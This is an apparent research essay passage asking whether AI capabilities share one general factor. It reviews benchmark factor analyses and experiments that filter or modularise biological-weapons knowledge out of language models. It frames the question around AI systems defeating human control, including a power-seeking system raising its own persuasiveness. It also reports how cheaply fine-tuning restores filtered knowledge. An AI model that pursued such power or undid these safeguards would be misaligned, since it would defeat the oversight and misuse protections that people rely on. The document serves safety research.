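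The theorem also doesn't show that ability in one world brings ability in another. An agent that could reach any position on a Go board would need a model of Go, but not of hospitals. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the agent must know which of two things that occur together causes the other. So even in this mathematical setting, two abilities that people would both call general differ.

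*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random and for worlds that they see only partly, provided that *δ* is below one half. The proof also shows that the test goals can require an agent to judge the odds without requiring it to act skilfully. In a partly hidden world, the best policy for these goals is to choose once between the two bets and then move about at random, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly, as people usually want them to.

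### Many small pieces and no single scale

Hanson has long doubted that there is one core. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he argued that progress in most fields comes in many small pieces, and that AI is probably no exception. If so, no single discovery would put one system far ahead of the others.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected developers to train AI on many specific fields, with little of what it learned in one carrying over to others. GPT-3 generalized more, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued it should. This is a fair point about how broad a single system can be, but it does not refute Hanson's point about progress, because a very broad system could still result from thousands of small improvements to its data, hardware and training.

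*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes two possibilities. If intelligence is compact, one method works efficiently across most real problems, so a system that gets better at predicting the weather also gets better at predicting elections. If intelligence is an ensemble, it consists of many narrow methods and some way of choosing, creating and coordinating them, so the system has to learn each field more or less separately. The essay concludes that AI would improve much more slowly in the second case, and might never become strongly superhuman because the gains would not justify the cost. That conclusion depends on gains in each field shrinking rapidly. The essay acknowledges that they may not shrink in winner-take-all contests, which could include some struggles for power.

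Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. A system is more general if it succeeds across a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight them, and combine the results. Equally reasonable ways of doing this could give the same system very different scores.

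Using humans as the standard does not solve the problem, because humans are bad at many tasks, such as sensing electric fields or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and leaving those tasks out would be arbitrary. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not establish wider ability, because the link between puzzle-solving and wider ability holds at most for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that far surpasses humans at some tasks and makes errors at others that few humans would make. They add that such errors do not prove a lack of intelligence, just as being fooled by an optical illusion does not prove it in humans.

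Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue strongly that no scale of intelligence is uniquely correct, but most of what the single-quantity view predicts could still be true. There is no uniquely correct way to combine height and shoe size into a measure of bigness, yet growing children generally gain both. Similarly, abilities could rise together even if nobody could agree how to weigh them. And if a machine were better than people at every task that mattered for keeping control, it would be ahead however those tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such an all-round superintelligence unlikely, but that forecast does not follow from the arbitrariness of the scale.

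### An explosion without a single intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and if intelligence is not one quantity, it is unclear what would grow in Good's intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had already offered a way around this problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He replaced general intelligence with any self-amplifying capacity, where a system with more of the capacity can create systems with proportionately more still. If such a capacity exists, other capacities that correlate with it will grow as it grows.

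Suppose the self-amplifying capacity is skill at designing AI systems, and each generation designs a successor that is 10% better at it. After 25 generations, design skill has grown more than tenfold. If persuasion improves by only 5% each generation, it still more than triples. If persuasion does not correlate with design skill, it stays where it was.

Nothing guarantees that the gains will continue. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, design skill never rises by more than about 21% in total, however many generations follow. But this limit applies whether intelligence is one thing or many.

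The danger therefore requires only that the capabilities used to defeat control improve along with AI design, not that all capabilities share one core. Some of them probably would improve this way. For example, designing AI systems involves a lot of programming, and programming skill also helps with breaking into computers.

Capabilities can be correlated without sharing a core, but such a correlation is less dependable. If two capabilities have improved together only because developers trained both, they could stop doing so once AI systems began to design their successors. Developers who still controlled that process could then keep the successors' persuasive ability low, while a system that sought power could increase it.

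## Whether AI models' capabilities rise together

Most of the evidence on whether models that are better in one field tend to be better in others comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Several teams have collected models' scores on many benchmarks and looked for a general factor like the one psychologists find in people's test results.

### How to calculate a general factor

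The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a coding test.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

The first step is to put the tests on the same scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Each test then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the two tests have a total variance of 2.

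Multiplying each model's two rescaled scores together and averaging the products gives the correlation between the tests, which is 0.8 here. The correlation would be 1 if the models had exactly the same relative positions on both tests, and 0 if the results had no linear relationship.

The last step is to find the weighted sum of the two test scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. Here the best weights are equal and give a variance of 1.8, which is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The difference between the two scores, scaled the same way, has the remaining variance of 0.2, which is the second eigenvalue. The weighted sum therefore accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. Statisticians call it the first principal component, and if all its weights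 are positive, researchers often treat it as a general factor.

Models can have different balances of abilities even when the figure is 90%. Model A is twice as good at coding as at mathematics and model B is the reverse, yet both get the same general score. The percentage describes differences across the whole table, and it is high here mainly because model D is far ahead of A and B on both tests.

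More generally, if *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Five tests with correlations of 0.875 would have a first eigenvalue of 4.5, which is 90% of the total variance of 5.

Real models come very close to this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5, so one component accounted for 90% of the variation, and the five benchmarks were weighted almost equally in it. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

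Some combination of tests always varies most, even in random data, so a first eigenvalue above 1 isn't enough to show that the tests are linked. Krakauer therefore shuffled each column of the table separately, which breaks any link between the tests, and repeated this 10,000 times. The first eigenvalue was below 2.06 in 95% of the shuffled tables, so the original table's 4.50 is far more than chance would produce. The original table's second eigenvalue was only 0.35, well below the level that would justify a second factor.

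### How strong the general factor is

Krakauer also looked for changes over time by dividing the models into four periods. This analysis left out the graduate-level science benchmark, which many models had not been tested on.

| Release period | Models | Variation that the first component accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
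| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer argues that capabilities rose together in 2023 because every company was using the same method, larger models and more data, and that capabilities began to diverge once companies specialised. If so, the general factor partly reflects how similar the companies' methods were.

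The 64% figure is weak evidence for this, because it comes from only four models, too few for the shuffling test. Recent models also get nearly everything right on some of these benchmarks. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences depend heavily on a few odd questions, and correlations tend to fall even without specialisation. The two middle periods, with seven models each, make a better comparison. The share on all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between them, but one or two unusual models could account for much of that drop.

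After subtracting the general factor from every score, Krakauer found that the remainders on different tests mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones on others. Five such remainders with equal variance correlate at −0.25 on average for any set of models. The positive correlations are more informative because they suggest two narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, one linking competition mathematics with graduate science and the other linking school arithmetic with programming.

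Larger samples also show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Factor analysis resembles the method above but excludes variation specific to each test. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variation, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second.

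In a simpler check, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Each pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common, and Epoch AI compared how the two ranked those models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test does.

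Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations are high because the models were released years apart. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, even if they ranked this year's models differently.

The strength of the factor also depends on how researchers scale the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted five factors to models' results on 19 reasoning and language tasks. With ordinary percentage scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns then converted the same scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where percentages squeeze models together. On that scale, the largest factor accounted for 41% and the next for 37%.

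Krakauer's five benchmarks leave out many of the capabilities that matter most for loss of control, such as persuasion, deception and the ability to carry out a plan over several weeks. The scores show that a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at science and coding too. This makes it plausible that such a model is also persuasive, but the scores don't establish it.

### One index and its second dimension

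Epoch AI gives each model a single score because results on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch uses the results of models that took several benchmarks to estimate how difficult each one is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the ability level that best fits each model's results. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would overrate a model that took only easy ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

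Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. This seriously limits the index as a measure of danger, because a system that was outstanding at hacking and poor at everything else could look harmless. A high score does not guarantee all-round competence either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models with the highest index scores and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

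Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind an earlier version of the index to find out what a single score leaves out. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks but accounted for only about half the variation, compared with Krakauer's 90%. One likely reason is that the benchmarks were more varied, and included tests of watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are.

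The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic tasks and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. This pattern fits Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggested that Anthropic had deliberately produced this profile by focusing on coding agents.

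Newer models differ in a similar way. Lee calculated separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These differences are small compared with both models' lead over GPT-5, which scored 150. Companies can evidently shift a model's relative strengths a little, but these scores do not show whether any company could raise one ability by 20 points without changing another.

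### Four axes instead of one

A single scale fits particularly badly when people take the tests as well, because it can't rank people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people solve visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models are the other way round.

A version of the index from September 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It builds on *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best guess. Each benchmark has four positive weights, one for each ability. The index predicts a score by adding up the test-taker's weighted abilities and comparing the total with the benchmark's difficulty. Because the abilities are added, a strong one can make up for a weak one.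 The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence** covers abstract and visual puzzles.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** covers graduate-level science and advanced mathematics.
- **Agentic capability** covers long tasks, such as software projects and paid remote work.
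- **Older question-answering** covers general-knowledge and reading tests that models had mostly mastered by 2024.

The four-axis version predicts scores much better than a single scale. The researchers estimated the log probability each version would give to every actual score if it had not seen that score, then added these up. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 points higher, with a standard error of 33, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may come from including people, whose strengths differ so much from those of the models. It would be useful to know how large the advantage is for AI models alone.

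The axes are much less certain than the gain in prediction. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different sets of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well, and at first repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. To make the runs agree, the researchers required human experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and favoured solutions in which each new model in a family was better than the one before it. Four axes without these assumptions predicted scores almost as well, so the data support several dimensions but don't establish which ones. The second assumption also builds in some of the shared improvement that is in dispute.

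Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, mostly on agentic capability. In the other six runs, the best models had overtaken average people on fluid intelligence by the end of August 2026, but in these four they had not. The positions of recent models on the axis for older question-answering are largely guesses, because no leading model since mid-2024 has been given the tests that define that axis most clearly.

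Four axes are compatible with a general factor, because scores on them can rise together, as scores on the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory do. The component view depends less on the number of axes than on whether developers can change a system's score on one axis without changing its scores on the others.

### Why a general factor need not have a single cause

A general factor is a pattern in a table of scores, and several different processes could produce it. One possibility is that a single ability drives all the results. Psychologists have debated this explanation for more than a century, but according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, they still have not agreed on where the general factor in people comes from or how it works in the brain.

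The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his theory that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, such as reading a table or keeping track of brackets, and having one makes a model no more likely to have another. Each test draws on 700 of them at random, and a model's score is the number of those 700 that it has. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, which is 70% of each test, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. By the formula above, five such tests have a first eigenvalue of 3.8, so one factor accounts for 76% of the variation even though the example includes no general ability.

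If Thomson was right, developers could not withhold all coding skills without also losing many that mathematics needs, but they could withhold the skills that only coding uses. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports the objection to his theory that some very narrow tests, which should draw on few elements, depend strongly on the general factor. Another difficulty is that some closely related tests, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards, correlate only modestly.

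A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate but help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a single general ability did.

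A model's abilities could similarly strengthen each other during training. Learning to code might help it follow long arguments, which would then help it write better code. In that case, a developer who limited one ability would also slow the growth of the others, even though they didn't depend on a shared underlying ability.

AI models' scores also have common causes that are not abilities. One is size, the number of adjustable values in a model's network, which its developer chooses. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between the 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for size, so size explains some of the general factor, but much of it remains. Training data is another common cause, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

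Different abilities can also respond to different choices by developers. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 openly available models to questions from six benchmarks. They chose to describe the results with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor for following instructions hardly changed with size, but was much higher in models trained on examples of instructions. Those models also tended to do worse on a benchmark of reasoning about stories, though this link was much less consistent. The study was observational, and developers who trained for instructions may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is causal, developers can raise at least one ability without making the model larger.

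The simplest explanation is that later models are better at everything. Cars built in 2020 have better engines and better radios than cars built in 1960, so engine and radio quality would correlate strongly across cars from those years, even though a better radio doesn't make a car faster. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remains among models of the same age.

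But differences in spending can still make capabilities rise together after the effect of time is removed. Among cars built in the same year, expensive ones tend to have both a better engine and a better radio because the manufacturer spent more on each. Likewise, a company with more computing power, staff and data can improve its models' mathematics and coding separately, and its models will do well on both.

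### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

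AI capabilities have risen together in some systems but not in others. AlphaGo got better at Go without becoming useful for anything else. Early large language models, by contrast, were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The single-quantity view's forecast would hold if AI models' capabilities rise together for a deep reason. If the link is contingent, a model that writes code would stay unpersuasive until somebody paid to make it persuasive, as the component view's approach requires.

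Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if general improvement were enough. This spending is not conclusive evidence either, since training on one industry's tasks might still bring large gains elsewhere.

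A better test would use a task so unusual that no developer had prepared for it. Models' scores on it should closely follow their general scores in a deep world, but not in a contingent one. Epoch AI points out two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which makes such failures look more common than they are.

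Visual puzzles come fairly close to such a test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture puzzles in which they had to work out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. That seems to favour the contingent world, but with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When the researchers combined the puzzles with their tests of tracking hidden objects and adapting to changing rules, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.86. Models generally did worse on pictures than on text, so weak vision may explain the low correlation for the puzzles better than a lack of general reasoning does.

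Another test would be possible if a company stopped working on one ability while its models improved in other ways. The neglected ability should keep improving at about the same rate in a deep world but stall in a contingent one. Similarly, if companies pursued increasingly different strategies, the general factor should weaken in a contingent world but not in a deep one. Krakauer's falling percentages fit a contingent world, but they come from too few models to settle the matter.

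These comparisons depend on how companies happened to train their models, and companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to know what they neglected. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they train a model on one ability and measure what happens to the rest.

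## Whether one capability can be added or left out

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training data contains no text about viruses. If that copy does worse on questions about viruses but equally well on everything else, the knowledge is separable. If it also does worse at chemistry and coding, those abilities depended on the same text. In the reverse experiment, the developer trains a finished model further on one task and then tests it on others.

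### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data filtered to exclude knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable values in its network) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter of two filters removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, the milder filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed.

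The usual benchmark for this subject offers four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the other three. The filtered models did no better than chance on it, but they scored about the same as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as models in which researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

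The filter is cheap to defeat in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 for somebody who already has the right texts. Collecting them may be the harder part, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the benchmark's makers spent over $200,000 on their questions and texts. The low price matters for security, but it does not show that the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning, because it could have learned it from those texts.

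Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. A long article on cheese-making, for example, may be deleted because of one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject they wanted to keep. In the most effective version, a placeholder replaced every token that a classifier had marked as medical.

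The largest of these filtered models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents instead of individual tokens, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model with medical tokens removed scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but it did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it in a model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles how a finished model internally processes a subject.

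The same approach works outside language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins but did not affect their performance on other proteins. When they left out only some families of viruses, the damage was largely limited to those families. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

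Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in both sets of experiments, but it is less clear whether it also becomes harder to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

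### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter only works on text that somebody has labelled correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make removal less sensitive to labelling mistakes. Before training, the team, which included several Anthropic researchers, reserved a few percent of each layer of the network for the subject they meant to remove, such as biology. Text labelled "biology" could then change only the reserved part. For some of the text on other subjects, they switched that part off, which forced the rest of the network to work without it. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

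They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model was slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less computing power. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after the strictest filtering they tried. After RMU, it took only 13 million. The full training set had contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two-thirds as much text as an ordinary model is trained on, which suggests that the method had removed most of the knowledge.

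The advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish ability. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of Spanish. Once the part of the model reserved for Spanish had begun to specialise, it also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories.

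In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They gave one model a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on data with that subject filtered out. Switching on several modules did not make any of them less effective. These results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

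These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with already trained models made up of many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which handle each token. They added new experts, trained the model so that dangerous knowledge moved into them, and then deleted those experts. In one model with 35 billion parameters, the deletion lowered the score on the biological weapons benchmark by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than 3. Some dangerous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts of the network that the method never changed, so the team then applied RMU lightly.

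After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary material, the score on dangerous biology rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% under the best competing method. But the developer puts the new experts back for this training, during which they can absorb dangerous knowledge again, and deletes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have these experts and so can't do the same. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer who wants to keep improving a model, but it is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to it.

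### When the missing information comes from outside

A model that has never learned a fact may still be able to use it when the fact is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but when given them, they did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to answer questions from a technical passage. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

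The test shows that whether a model lacks knowledge depends on the tools and information it can access, as well as on its training. A model without internet access may lack a capability that it has once it is connected to a search engine. But the test was easy, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them. It does not show that a filtered model could work through a hundred papers and plan months of laboratory work.

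Some methods applied after training block this route by disrupting how the model processes the subject, even when the text is in its context. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining such a method with filtering the training data worked better than either alone. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may offer little extra help if its information comes from a search tool, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is somewhat reassuring about people misusing models, but less so about loss of control, where the system itself searches and no person needs to understand the results.

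### Training on one task and testing on others

If abilities share a core, practice at one task should improve others. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. They used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, to answer customers' questions at a simulated computer-parts company, using 23 software tools and the company's records. After the model practised once on each of 1,000 tasks, its success rate on 150 tasks it had not practised rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on four benchmarks from other organisations.

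| Test | Before | After | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, unpractised tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 15% |
| Single software commands (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 24% |
| Several commands at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Customer service for a shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 24% |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 8% |

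The four gains outside Corecraft ranged from 2 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with 11.4 on Corecraft itself. A model that already scores 91% cannot gain 11 points, so the share of failures eliminated is a fairer comparison. By that measure, three of the four outside gains were larger than the gain on Corecraft.

The retail benchmark is close to Corecraft's subject, so improvement there is unsurprising. Toolathlon is a better test because its tasks include marking students' assignments and managing servers. But all four benchmarks require an agent to call software tools, and Mehta and colleagues report no results for mathematics, medicine or writing. The gains could come from one fairly broad component, skill at using tools, without any rise in general intelligence.

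Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to Corecraft's realism, variety and quality, but they trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a less realistic version. They also work for Surge AI, which makes Corecraft and has a commercial interest in showing that such environments are worth buying.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at Meta, obtained much less encouraging results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. In early experiments across several environments, as the model's success in its training environment rose, its success in the others fell. Most of the study is therefore about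 how to limit this decline.

Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for the science laboratory than training in the household did, although household tasks look much more like laboratory work, so realism does not explain which environments did the least damage. Liu and colleagues point to two other properties, how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the tasks need. Neither property alone puts the four environments in the right order. The shop did less damage than the household despite needing the least planning of the four, and more damage than the laboratory despite presenting more information. Four environments are too few to establish either explanation by correlation. The researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, which consistently reduced the harm to other tasks, but they did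 not vary the amount of planning in the same way.

Results for reasoning problems are mixed too. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by that training and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Individual models varied widely. One model trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while a coding model gained about 30 points in coding and lost about 23 elsewhere.

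These 18 models came from different developers who used different methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on questions from those less formal fields improved mathematics and coding, but the gains did not reliably carry over from one such field to another. If reasoning were a single skill that training strengthens, the benefit should have gone both ways between the formal and less formal fields.

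*From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey of training environments, similarly reports strong transfer among mathematics, coding and science but very little from abstract logic puzzles. It also notes that training only on very hard competition mathematics can badly damage performance on simple programming tasks. The survey attributes the strong transfer to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the text models first learn from. If that is right, further training partly brings out abilities a model already has, and transfers best in subjects where the model has more of them.

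Corecraft's model was more than ten times the size of any that Hu and colleagues or Liu and colleagues used, so larger models may simply transfer more of what they learn to other tasks. None of these studies tested this by giving the same practice to models of very different sizes and measuring unrelated abilities. For now, the drops in performance outside the practised field fit the contingent world better than the deep one, where every gain should be general.

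### Whether knowledge separates more easily than skill

The removal experiments support the view that developers can leave out specific knowledge. Removing virology, medicine or biology had little effect on performance in other subjects, and the filtered models could still reason about a passage on the subject they lacked. The experiments don't show whether developers can also leave out general skills such as planning and reasoning.

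The second half is mostly untested, and none of these experiments tried to remove planning or reasoning. Filtering them out would likely be difficult because they appear in so many kinds of text. Recipes, football reports and detective stories all contain some planning, and a developer who deleted every such text would have little left. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects text about a subject, which is only a stand-in for text that makes a model more capable.

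Two of the removed subjects, speaking Spanish and programming in Lisp, are better described as skills than as knowledge. Both were removed about as cleanly as the sciences, at least when measured by how well a model predicts such text. As with virology, a model learns them from a small and recognisable part of its training data. By contrast, other teams that filtered out toxic text ended up with models that were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but fails for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge.

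Even removing knowledge may not fully remove an ability, because a model learns some of what it needs for one subject from related subjects. As the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins still showed 36% of this improvement, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on mutations in non-viral proteins then closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of viruses. A developer who filters out a dangerous subject may therefore find that later training on harmless data restores part of the ability.

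Roland and colleagues offer an explanation for why removal nevertheless works better in larger models. A small model is still learning how sentences work, and it can learn that from any text. In their smallest experiment, with 26 million parameters, a model that had never seen stories on a certain topic predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. A larger model already knows how sentences work, so more of its further improvement in virology has to come from virology texts. If that continues, specific knowledge will become more separable as models grow, until a model can work out the missing facts itself.

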